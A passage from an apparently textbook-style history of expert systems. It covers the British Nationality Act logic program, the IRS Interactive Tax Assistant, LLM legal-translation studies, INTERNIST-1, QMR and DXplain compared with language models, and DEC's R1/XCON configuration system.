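The clauses ran inside APES, an expert-system shell that chains backward from the user's query. In the published example, the user asks whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984 under any section of the Act.

Under one rule, Peter is a citizen on a given date if he is alive, acquired citizenship on or before that date and has not lost it since. The program therefore looks for a way he could have acquired it, and tries section 1(1). It asks the user when Peter was born (3 May 1983), whether he died before the date in the query (no), whether he was born in the United Kingdom (yes) and who his father is.

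The user types "why" instead of giving a name, and APES prints the rules it is working through, starting from the question it has just asked. Peter's father is one of his parents, so if his father was a British citizen on 3 May 1983, Peter had a qualifying parent. Peter would then have acquired citizenship that day under section 1(1), because the other conditions already hold, and he would still have it in January 1984 unless he had lost it in between.

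The user now answers "William", and the program has to establish whether William is a citizen. He was born in 1952, so section 1(1) cannot apply to him, but section 11(1) can. It gave British citizenship to people who, just before the Act came into force, were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies and had the right of abode in the United Kingdom under the Immigration Act 1971. The program asks whether William met each condition, and the user answers yes to both. It then asks whether Peter has ever renounced his citizenship or been deprived of it. He has not, so the program confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). It never asks about Peter's mother, because one qualifying parent is enough.

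When the user types "how", the program displays the rule about holding citizenship and the four facts that satisfied it. Typing "how 2" shows the clause for section 1(1), which established the second fact, that Peter acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983. Anyone who doubts the answer can compare that clause with the section itself, whereas a doctor who doubted one of MYCIN's rules usually had only a specialist's judgement to check it against. The nationality program also did not need certainty factors, because the Act's provisions state definite conclusions.

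The consultation requires some legal knowledge from the user. Whether William had the right of abode is a question of law under a different statute, the 1971 Act, and the program accepts whatever answer it receives. Sergot and colleagues suggested that an expert or a second program covering that Act could supply the answer. Their group later translated part of the 1971 Act too.

### When failure to prove counts as disproof

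Prolog treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails, which logicians call negation as failure. This depends on the closed-world assumption that anything the program cannot prove is false.

The method suits exceptions such as section 11(2), which bars certain people from the citizenship that section 11(1) would otherwise give them. The program looks for proof that the bar applies to William, finds none and treats him as not barred. This is safe if the rules include every exception and the program has all the relevant facts. Sergot and colleagues acknowledge that it is notoriously hard to find every legal provision that might bear on a case.

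Negation as failure gives the wrong result for abandoned babies. Section 1(2) treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". A direct translation would make the child a citizen if the program could not show that the child had no qualifying parent. But if nobody knows who the parents are, the program finds no evidence of a qualifying parent and treats that as proof that there was none. It then refuses citizenship, when the Act requires it to be granted.

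The team fixed this by making the program prove the negative statement. To show that a child had no qualifying parent, it now has to identify both parents and establish that neither was a citizen or settled at the time of the birth. If either parent is unknown, the proof fails and the child is a citizen. If both are known, there were too many possibilities to write rules for proving that they did not qualify, so the team had the program ask the user.

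The work also uncovered a gap in the Act. If the authorities later identify a baby's parents and find that neither qualified, the reason for treating the child as a citizen no longer holds, but the Act has no provision for this. The example supports the team's claim that translating a statute into logic can help the people who draft it. Home Office officials who had worked on the Act made a similar observation when they saw the program in January 1984.

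### Good character and contested law

The Act also uses terms it does not define, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The team's simplest way of handling these was to leave them in the answer as conditions, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases but decided against it. They treated official discretion much as they treated undefined terms. Where the Secretary of State may extend a twelve-month limit to six years, one rule covers the ordinary limit, and another applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend it.

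Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, revisits his 1986 attack on this kind of work. He argues that the problem is much larger than vague terms, because law has no agreed core of meaning that a programmer could copy into rules. Its meaning emerges from argument between opposing sides. He imagines two opponents in court, each waving a printout that declares him the winner. He also cites interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers. One who handled licensing cases told them that courts had defined every word of the statute, and that the businesses involved would pay to argue any tiny point. The interviews also include the view that almost every case depends on the judge.

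Sergot and colleagues had already said that they wanted only to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases and had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general. In their view, citizenship under the Act depends mainly on concrete matters such as dates and places of birth, and vague terms appear only at the lowest level of detail.

This answers part of Leith's objection. Barristers work on disputes, so their experience is weak evidence about the many people whose citizenship nobody contests. Two lawyers would probably agree about Peter. But when the meaning of a section is disputed, the program can only apply the reading its programmers chose.

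*The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, from the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, points to the risk that the program could reason correctly from a user's misunderstanding to a wrong conclusion. The user has to decide whether a vague condition holds, but only courts and tribunals can settle what it means. Nobody knows how often such errors would have happened. The program's developers tried it on a limited number of real and hypothetical people but gave no count of right and wrong answers, and it never went beyond a proof of concept.

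### The Interactive Tax Assistant

Leith thought that most supposedly working legal expert systems were little better than "a list of boxes to tick". The Interactive Tax Assistant, a free tool on the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website, is close to that. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The Filing Season* (2026) lists some of the questions the tool covers, including whether someone qualifies as a dependent, whether a pension payment is taxable and whether a taxpayer can claim the Child Tax Credit. The tool remains in service, and the IRS (2026) directed taxpayers to it in a news release on 9 April.

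The user picks a topic and answers questions one screen at a time until a response appears. *Where's My Refund*, a page of guidance on IRS tools, explains that users may need to collect figures such as their income beforehand. Users can go back and change an answer, and the tool can carry answers over from some topics to others.

A series of questions like this forms a decision tree, in which each answer leads either to another question or to a result. Sergot and colleagues sketched the beginning of one for the nationality act. It branches on date of birth, then place of birth, then a parent's citizenship. Each complete path from the first question to a result corresponds to one rule. They thought trees shared many advantages of rule-based systems, but noted that a tree suits only the kind of problem its author had in mind. Leith called such question-and-answer sites a distant relative of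 the expert system. The Assistant still acts as an advisory system, since it applies tax law to the user's answers and leaves the user to decide what to put on the return.

A tax assistant's answers can depart from the law they are based on. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, trace this to what they call simplexity. In *Simplexity* (2025), they define it as the government presenting the law as clear and simple without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to reduce it. They also see a benefit, explaining on the tax blog Procedurally Taxing that simplexity lets the IRS describe the law in ways the public is more likely to understand.

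In an earlier article, Blank and Osofsky (2023) found that some of the Assistant's answers were consistent with tax law and others simplified it in the taxpayer's favour. According to a review of their work published on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent research, simplification can also work against taxpayers and treat different groups unequally. Someone with an accountant may hear about an exception that a simplified answer omits.

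Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, retells one of Blank and Osofsky's examples. A recent graduate who has just started work at a large company is considering an MBA. The graduate asks the Assistant whether the cost would be tax-deductible and receives guidance that is too favourable. Relying on such an answer carries some risk, because taxpayers misled by informal guidance, automated or not, have limited ability to seek legal relief. The nationality program's answer about good character at least showed the user what remained to be decided, whereas a simplified answer gives the graduate no such warning.

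A good set of questions helps only if someone works through it. IRS staff have a similar tool, the Interactive Tax Law Assistant, which they must use when answering tax law questions at walk-in centres. Auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) made 91 unannounced visits to these centres. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*, in 19 instances employees gave incomplete or inaccurate answers after not working through the required prompts thoroughly. Many of these were brief exchanges, for example with a greeter at the front desk. TIGTA (2026), in *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance*, recommended refresher training on the tool, and the IRS agreed.

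### Language models as translators

Sadri translated the British Nationality Act by hand. Researchers are now testing whether language models can do this kind of work, and the results so far contain many errors.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) compares three ways of using a language model to turn 20 traffic rules into Prolog. The model got 12 right working directly from ordinary English and 11 right starting from Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process. It got 15 right with a method that split the translation into four stages. With so few rules, a lead of three over direct translation is only weak evidence that the staged method is better. All three methods failed on the same three rules, and the staged method also failed on one that both of the others got right.

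Tax law proved harder for the models of 2025. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports strong results when people had already translated the statutes into logic. Without those translations, a model had to convert both the relevant statutory rules and the facts of the case into logic. All the larger models then solved at least 10 per cent of the cases, which is a low minimum, although OpenAI's o3 got its best results in this setting.

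A program can also run without errors and still misstate the law. In *Time as Structure* (2026), a language model translated rules extracted from 45 legal documents into Catala, a programming language designed for law. Forty of the resulting programs ran. The researchers then compared the dates and durations these programs calculated with those extracted by another part of the system. Only 20 pairs of values could be compared directly, and six of them disagreed. One disagreement exposed a duration that the system had misread because of scanning errors. Agreement doesn't prove the values are correct, because both could come from the same misread date.

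Researchers can check a program translated from a statute by comparing its answers with known ones. *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of legal reasoning tasks, includes Prolog programs that language models wrote from statutes. Its builders accepted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the known correct answer. If it failed, they gave the model the error messages and one more attempt. They discarded the program if that failed too. This removes many faulty translations, but a program can still reach the right answer in one case through a rule that would give the wrong answer in another.

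People who translate law into code also make mistakes. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a Catala version of family-benefit rules that matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another encoding of the law. The study also found that earlier work usually checked legal programs against the government's own code, a calculator or other encodings. None of the projects it reviewed had tested legal rules against independent records of real outcomes as the law changed over time. The study's own system, LexTemporis, makes that comparison with records that include insurers' decisions, and applies the law in force on the date of each case.

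## INTERNIST-1 and DXplain: diagnosis across internal medicine

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1 in the 1970s to diagnose disease across all of internal medicine, the non-surgical care of adults. It had to name every major disease a patient had, whereas MYCIN only had to identify an infection well enough to choose a drug. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, does a similar job to INTERNIST-1 and is still in use.

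### What makes diagnosis hard

One fault can hide another. If a car has a flat battery and an empty tank, the engine does not crank, so the driver cannot notice that it gets no fuel. According to Stefik and colleagues, some diagnostic programs ignore this problem by assuming that there is only one fault. They also point out that faults can come and go, like a loose cable that loses contact only on rough roads, and a mechanic may have to shake the car to find it. Instruments can fail too, and a fuel gauge stuck at half full will lead the mechanic to look in the wrong place.

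Some measurements are expensive, dangerous or impossible to take, so the diagnostician has to choose which to take. A doctor can freely ask about appetite, but a liver biopsy means putting a needle into the patient. Some programs diagnose a device from a model of how it works, but nobody fully understands the human body, so a doctor often has to combine partial accounts that do not quite agree.

### Disease profiles

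The Pittsburgh team first tried to build a program that reasoned from the causes of disease. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that the computer scientist Harry Pople based it on causal knowledge drawn from Jack Myers, a doctor whom other leading clinicians consulted on their most puzzling cases. The program's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. It also looked for a single explanation for all the findings, so it never reached a diagnosis if the patient had two independent diseases or a stray finding that no disease explained. The team gave up after a year, and Myers suggested a simpler approach.

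In the new version, each disease had a profile, a list of the symptoms, signs, test results and risk factors that doctors had reported in patients with it. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the two numbers attached to each finding in a profile. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly the finding should make a doctor suspect the disease. A 0 means the finding is too common to be a clue, and a 5 means it occurs only in that disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, fever has a frequency of 4 because most patients with the disease have one, and an evoking strength of 0 because most people with a fever have something else.

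Each finding has a third number, its import, which is the same for every disease. Import runs from 1, for a finding a doctor can easily disregard, to 5, for one the final diagnosis must explain.

By 1982, after 15 person-years of work, the knowledge base contained more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. It also contained about 2,600 links between diseases. One link, for example, recorded that alcoholic hepatitis can cause kidney failure.

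Myers had a photographic memory, but he insisted on taking the profiles from published research. A profile included a finding only if two separate groups had observed it in patients. Writing one profile usually meant reading 50 to 250 articles over two to four weeks. The frequencies came from these articles, while the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgement of Myers and other senior doctors. In a later test, experts at seven sites worked from the same 109 articles on abscesses around the kidney and produced very similar profiles.

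This kind of knowledge also goes out of date slowly. Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by 1 to 3 per cent a year, whereas recommended treatments can change within a few years.

### Scoring, questioning and starting again

The doctor begins a consultation by typing in the patient's findings, along with any the doctor has checked for and not found. The program lists every disease that could explain at least one of the findings present, and scores each disease. A disease gains points for the findings it explains. It loses points for findings that people with the disease tend to have but this patient doesn't, and for the patient's findings that it doesn't explain.

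| Value on the scale | Evoking strength, if the disease explains the finding | Frequency, if the patient lacks the finding | Import, if the disease leaves the finding unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | -1 | -2 |
| 2 | +10 | -4 | -6 |
| 3 | +20 | -7 | -10 |
| 4 | +40 | -15 | -20 |
| 5 | +80 | -30 | -40 |

The points rise steeply, so one very specific finding can outweigh many vague ones.

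Suppose a patient has jaundice, fever, tenderness in the upper right abdomen, a history of alcoholism and a swollen toe, but no cramping abdominal pain. Two possible diagnoses are alcoholic hepatitis and a gallstone blocking the bile duct. In the scores below, the evoking strengths and frequencies for hepatitis come from its published profile. The gallstone values and all the imports are invented for illustration.

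| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Gallstone |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | +4 | +10 |
| Tenderness | +10 | +10 |
| Fever | +1 | +4 |
| Alcoholism | +10 | -6 (unexplained) |
| Swollen toe | -10 (unexplained) | -10 (unexplained) |
| No cramping pain | -1 | -15 |
| Total | 14 | -7 |

Hepatitis leads by 21 points. The program next determines which diseases compete with hepatitis and which might be present alongside it. Two diseases compete if everything that one leaves unexplained is also left unexplained by the other. Hepatitis leaves only the toe unexplained, while the gallstone leaves the toe and the alcoholism unexplained. Adding the gallstone to hepatitis would therefore explain nothing more, so the two compete. Gout would explain the toe but not the jaundice, which hepatitis explains. The patient could have both, so the program sets gout aside for later. This rule lets the program handle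 several diseases in one patient without searching through every combination.

The program concludes the leading disease at once if it has no competitors, or if it is at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. The threshold is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Otherwise the program asks questions, and the scores determine what kind:

- If five or more diseases are within 45 points of the leader, it asks about findings that are common in them, because negative answers will eliminate some.
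- If two to four are that close, it asks about findings that separate them.
- If the nearest competitor is 46 to 89 points behind, it asks about findings specific to the leader.

With a gap of 21 points, the program looks for findings that separate hepatitis from the gallstone. It asks all the useful questions about history and physical examination before moving to laboratory tests, and leaves the most expensive or invasive tests for last. Suppose the earlier answers don't change the gap, and a liver biopsy then shows Mallory bodies, which are abnormal clumps of protein in liver cells. Their evoking strength for hepatitis is 3, so hepatitis gains 20 points. If their import is 4, the gallstone loses 20 because it doesn't explain them. The lead grows to 61, and the program switches to findings specific to hepatitis. It asks whether the biopsy also shows a particular pattern of white blood cells,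 which has the same evoking strength and, we assume, the same import. If it does, the lead reaches 101 and the program concludes that the patient has alcoholic hepatitis.

It then removes every finding that hepatitis explains and starts again with the toe. In this second round, any disease linked to hepatitis would receive bonus points. The program stops when none of the remaining findings has an import above 2. If it runs out of useful questions while several diseases are still competing, it usually prints them in order of score without choosing one.

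Miller and colleagues reproduce a run on a real patient, a woman over 55, with 50 findings present and 15 absent. The program narrowed her liver problem to two diseases, asked about findings such as cholesterol and fatty deposits in the skin, and concluded that she had chronic active hepatitis. It then accounted for the fluid in her abdomen and moved on to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, whose score included a bonus for its link to hepatitis. The program next requested the result of a spinal fluid test, which had not been done. Because encephalopathy was already close to the threshold for a conclusion and no useful questions remained, the program relaxed its rule and made that diagnosis too.

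### The 1982 evaluation

That case came from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which an expert discusses a difficult hospital case before learning what the pathologists found. To evaluate the program, the team went through the first 42 cases of 1969 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base, for a total of 43 major diagnoses. The team compared INTERNIST-1 with the hospital's doctors and the experts who discussed the cases.

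| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, three fewer than the hospital doctors and ten fewer than the discussants. The selection of cases helped the program, which could never diagnose a disease it had no profile for. Miller and colleagues estimated that its knowledge base covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75 per cent, a patient with three major diagnoses would have about a 42 per cent chance of having all three covered. But the journal's cases were also much harder than those most doctors see.

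The most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. Once the program had made a diagnosis, it treated everything in that disease's profile as explained, and it could not withdraw the diagnosis if contrary evidence appeared. The profiles also mixed the causes of a disease with its effects. In one case, the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy and counted the patient's low blood potassium as explained. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy but does not result from it, so the program should have looked for another cause for the low potassium.

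INTERNIST-1 could not reason about time or anatomy. It diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis because it could not tell whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the stomach. It sometimes failed to recognise how severe a problem was. It also counted related findings twice, as MYCIN did. For example, a high level of one form of bilirubin in the blood usually means the urine contains bilirubin too, but the program added points to the same diseases for each finding. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

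### CADUCEUS and QMR

Pople set out to correct these faults in a successor, CADUCEUS. It was to have a layer of intermediate states, such as abnormal processing of bilirubin, between the findings and the diseases. A disease could then explain a finding only if the program had confirmed the state that produced it, and two findings from the same state would count only once.

The new profiles needed details of timing, location and severity that published studies rarely reported consistently. Myers had already put a decade of work into the old profiles, and Miller recalls him saying that he did not have another "person-century" left for the new ones.

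Miller and Myers instead kept the profiles and changed how doctors used them. An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, including time to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, and required an account on a computer at Stanford. The team had also come to doubt what Miller called the "Greek Oracle" model behind the program, in which doctors handed over the whole case and waited for an answer, even though most keep some diagnostic ability when a case is difficult.

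Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, ran on a personal computer and answered smaller questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could look up the usual findings in a disease, or ask which diseases resemble gout. Given fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, QMR returned 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. If a doctor already suspected a disease, QMR could list the findings for and against it and suggest what to check next. It could still run a full consultation in the style of INTERNIST-1.

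QMR became a commercial product in the 1990s but is no longer on sale. Miller suspects that buyers received too little training. At medical meetings, he had found that even very capable doctors needed more than an hour's lecture and had to work through their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

### DXplain and the language models of 2024

DXplain has lasted longer. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* dates its first version to 1984. A doctor enters findings from a fixed vocabulary, and the program returns a ranked list of diseases. Clicking on a disease shows the findings that support it and others that would strengthen the case for it. The earlier *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* compared DXplain, QMR and two other programs on 105 difficult cases and found that none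 came first on every measure.

DXplain's knowledge base now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues compared DXplain with ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

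ChatGPT and Gemini received the text of each case and had to list at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain cannot read a narrative, so three doctors marked the findings in each case. If at least two of them marked a finding, two of the researchers translated it into DXplain's vocabulary. Neither the doctors nor these two researchers knew the diagnosis. A system succeeded if the correct disease appeared anywhere in its first 25 diagnoses.

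| Correct diagnosis in the first 25 | DXplain | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| With laboratory results | 72% (26 of 36) | 64% (23) | 58% (21) |
| Without laboratory results | 56% (20) | 42% (15) | 39% (14) |

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant. DXplain's scores also depended on the researchers entering every finding. Doctors currently enter only the findings they think relevant, and when the researchers did the same, DXplain's score with laboratory results fell to 64 per cent, level with ChatGPT's. The laboratory that develops DXplain ran the study, which tested language models from early 2024.

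How a language model is questioned may matter as much as the choice of system. Feldman and colleagues cite another test of GPT-4 on the same 36 cases, in which the correct diagnosis was among its first six answers 61 per cent of the time. In their own test with laboratory results, it was among the first five 36 per cent of the time. The one extra answer is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

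DXplain missed nine diagnoses in every version of the test, although all 36 were in its knowledge base. Some patients had a rare disease but only vague findings such as fever and anaemia, and in that situation the program favours common diseases. Other misses came from faults in the knowledge base. The profile of cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of proteins in the blood, lacked one relevant finding. The profile of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. The case notes were also misleading for one patient, who had bleeding around the brain although the recorded scan showed none.

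The systems often failed on different cases. DXplain listed the diagnosis in seven of the 12 cases that ChatGPT missed and nine of the 14 that Gemini missed. At least one language model listed the diagnosis in six of the nine that DXplain missed. In the best version of each test, the three systems together listed the diagnosis in 33 of the 36 cases, though a doctor would have had to sort through up to 75 suggestions per case.

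Feldman and colleagues propose combining DXplain with a language model. The model would pick out the findings from a patient's notes and translate them into DXplain's vocabulary, which would remove most of the typing. It could also be prompted to reconsider its own list of diagnoses using DXplain's suggestions. When the model found a disease that DXplain had missed, its explanation could help the developers correct that disease's profile. They had done some preliminary work on extracting findings, but the study did not test the combined system.

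### Newer models and comparisons with doctors

Feldman and colleagues tested the systems alone. An earlier study with the same 36 cases had found that consulting a diagnostic program helped people, with medical students improving the most. Language models can also help. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 20 clinicians 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Without help, the clinicians included the correct diagnosis in their first ten suggestions about a third of the time. The figure rose to 44.4 per cent with internet search and other standard references, and to 51.7 per cent when they also had AMIE, a Google language model trained for diagnosis. AMIE alone scored 59.1 per cent, so the clinicians did not take full advantage of its suggestions.

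Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published teaching cases. The models received each case in stages and first had to give a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that might explain the early findings. Here they often failed more than 80 per cent of the time. Given all the information, they named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

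The 80 per cent failure rate is not directly comparable with the DXplain study's results because the scoring was far stricter. Feldman and colleagues gave credit for one correct disease anywhere in a list of 25, whereas Rao and colleagues failed any answer that omitted a correct option or included a wrong one. The models' overall accuracy was between 81 and 90 per cent, so many of the failed lists were probably nearly right. Rao and colleagues also switched off web search and the optional reasoning settings, and did not compare the models with doctors or an expert system.

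Like INTERNIST-1, Microsoft's MAI-DxO gathers evidence as it goes. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. *Science* published a study of the system in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians using reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. MAI-DxO also chose tests with a lower estimated cost than the physicians, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

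MAI-DxO had a harder task than the systems in the DXplain study, which all received the evidence at the start and could offer 25 answers. It had to decide what to find out and then settle on a diagnosis. However, its hard cases came from a journal, so the underlying models may have seen some of them in training. That advantage may be small, since AMIE still scored 55.4 per cent on the 56 journal cases that did not overlap with its training data.

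The models were also much newer. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger models, though the panel added more. The physicians in the comparison worked alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases.

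None of these newer studies included DXplain, so its small lead over GPT-4 is a poor guide to how it would compare with the models of 2026. DXplain still has the advantage of producing the same list each time from the same findings and showing doctors which findings support each disease. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that MAI-DxO's results come from simulations and do not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans to study the system in a hospital.

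## R1: configuring computers to order

R1 was an expert system that turned a customer's order for a computer into a complete set of assembly diagrams. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on it in December 1978 for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC put it into regular use in January 1980 and called it XCON, for "expert configurer". R1 had to build each answer out of parts, whereas INTERNIST-1 and DXplain chose from a list of diseases.

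### The task

DEC offered its customers many options. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that most of the systems DEC sold were one of a kind. A typical machine in the VAX-11 line had about 90 components. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. Small omissions could cause long delays. An account from the University of Auckland describes installations of other companies' computers that stood idle for weeks because a cable was missing or had to come by air from Brazil.

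DEC had already tried and failed three times to automate the work. Bobrow and colleagues attribute the failures partly to conventional programming, which made it hard to add knowledge later or to see how the pieces of a program affected one another.

In *R1*, McDermott (1980) divides the job into two tasks. The configurer must add any parts missing from the order, and decide where each part goes and what it connects to. Each task can affect the other. For example, if the circuit boards on an order do not fit in the boxes the customer bought, the order needs another box.

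R1 had a database of the 420 components that DEC supported for the VAX-11/780, with about eight properties for each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could control. The rules for combining components were harder to collect, because much of that knowledge had never been written down.

McDermott estimates that a configuration took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways forward at each, so the number of possible routes has 478 digits. Stefik and colleagues calculated that the practical limit for checking every possibility is a seven-digit number.

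Stefik and colleagues classify this kind of work as design, which they say shares many requirements with planning. In both, only a tiny fraction of the possible solutions are acceptable, and a choice made for one part limits the choices for others. It is also usually impossible to tell whether a partial solution will lead to a complete one. DENDRAL could discard a partial molecule as soon as it broke a constraint, but it is seldom so clear that a half-filled cabinet should be rejected. R1 counts as a planning system because it arranged parts within constraints, although a plan in the everyday sense arranges actions in time.

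### Six subtasks

R1 divided every job into the same six subtasks and did them in the same order. The April 1980 version had 772 rules, of which 106 produced the printed output and the rest belonged to the subtasks.

| Subtask | What R1 did | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Check the order | Replaced parts with the wrong voltage or frequency and added major missing parts | 196 |
| Fill the main cabinets | Placed the processor, memory, adaptors and power supplies | 87 |
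| Fill the expansion cabinets | Put boxes in the cabinets and circuit boards in the boxes | 256 |
| Assign panels | Matched connection panels to boards and devices | 30 |
| Lay out the floor | Arranged the cabinets and free-standing devices | 61 |
| Choose cables | Found or added a cable for each connection | 36 |

McDermott took this sequence largely from the people who did the work, but R1 handled the opening check differently. People tended to assume that an order was sound and deal with problems as they came up, which sometimes meant redoing earlier work. R1 checked for problems before placing anything, although this wasted some effort on sound orders. It made sure, for example, that there was at least one master tape drive for every seven drives that depended on one.

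### How R1 chose a rule

One rule quoted by Stefik and colleagues concerns power for the unibus, a shared channel that connects the computer to terminals, disk drives and other devices. The adaptor that links the unibus to the rest of the machine needs a power supply and a particular voltage regulator, the H7101. In short form, the rule runs:

> If the current task is assigning a power supply, a unibus adaptor is in a known position in a cabinet, there is space for its power supply, and a power supply is available but an H7101 regulator is not, then add an H7101 regulator to the order.

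McDermott wrote R1 in OPS4, a production-rule language developed at Carnegie Mellon, and in 1980 the team rewrote it in the next version, OPS5. Both languages chain forward, firing one rule on each cycle. Forward chaining suits R1's task because the whole order is available at the start.

Suppose the adaptor is in place and a power supply is available, but the customer has not ordered the H7101 regulator. The rule above fires and adds one. Two other rules then match, a general rule that installs a power supply for any module that needs one and an adaptor rule that installs a power supply together with the regulator. If the general rule fired, the adaptor would get its power supply without the regulator.

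OPS avoids this by preferring the special case, as in Dabrowski and Fong's factory example. The adaptor rule matches everything the general rule does and the regulator as well, so it fires. It fills the space for the power supply, so the general rule no longer applies. When neither match was a special case of the other, the choice often made no difference, as when R1 had to choose which of two identical disk drives to connect first.

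The same preference helped R1 move from task to task. The six subtasks contained many smaller ones, and working memory held a marker naming the task in progress. Each rule had conditions that tied it to one task. Each task also had a rule that checked only the marker and, when it fired, ended the task. Because this was the most general of the task's rules, it could fire only when none of the others applied. R1 therefore did everything it could within a task before leaving it, and nobody had to write a test for whether the task was complete.

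### Why R1 rarely undid a decision

McDermott originally expected R1 to work by trial and error, with some rules proposing an extension to the configuration and others accepting or rejecting it. The rejecting rules proved unnecessary. If R1 made its decisions in the right order, each one affected only parts of the machine that had not yet been configured, so R1 did not need to revise earlier decisions.

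The order of steps mattered for tape and disk drives because they connect through adaptors that share cabinet space with the memory and the unibus adaptors. R1 first assigned the dependent tape drives to their masters, which established how many devices needed a connection. It also placed the memory and unibus adaptors before assigning drives, so it could determine how much space was left. A person who connected the drives too early might have to move them later. McDermott found that novices often made decisions in the wrong order or lost track of information they would need again, and that even experienced configurers sometimes had to backtrack.

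This method, which McDermott calls Match, works only if somebody can find a suitable order for its decisions. Stefik and colleagues see that condition as both the method's strength and its weakness. Without such an order, a program has to search, or postpone its choices until it has more information, as the genetics planner MOLGEN did.

R1 had to search when it placed circuit boards on the unibus. The boards plug into backplanes, which are frames with four or nine slots, and the backplanes go into boxes. Each board needs the right kind of slot, enough power and, in some cases, space for a panel in the same cabinet. R1 could satisfy these requirements one board at a time.

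The boards should also follow a preferred sequence along the unibus, based on how urgently each needs the processor to respond and how fast it transfers data. Suppose the next board in the sequence needs a nine-slot backplane, but the box has room for only a four-slot one. R1 can leave the space empty and keep to the sequence, or fill it with a later board. Keeping to the sequence is better unless space runs out, which R1 cannot determine until it has tried to place all the boards.

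R1 therefore made several attempts. If it estimated that there was enough space, it tried the preferred sequence. If that failed, it started again and allowed small departures from the sequence wherever they saved space. A further attempt allowed any departure that saved space. If the boards still did not fit, R1 added a box to the order and tried again.

This is a form of the bin-packing problem, in which objects of different sizes must fit into a limited number of containers. McDermott knew of no general way to solve it without search, and acknowledged that R1's search was not fully adequate. The exception was large, since the subtask that contained it had a third of R1's rules.

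The floor plan later required search too. Early versions of R1 assumed that the room was endlessly long and laid out the machine in a straight line, so they could not calculate the length of some cables. In late 1980 the team added about 100 rules that let R1 search for a layout suited to the shape of the room and the customer's wishes.

### From prototype to factory

The first prototype took about three person-months to build and had about 250 rules. When McDermott demonstrated it in April 1979, it could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules. Most of the additions dealt with special situations, which required about twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

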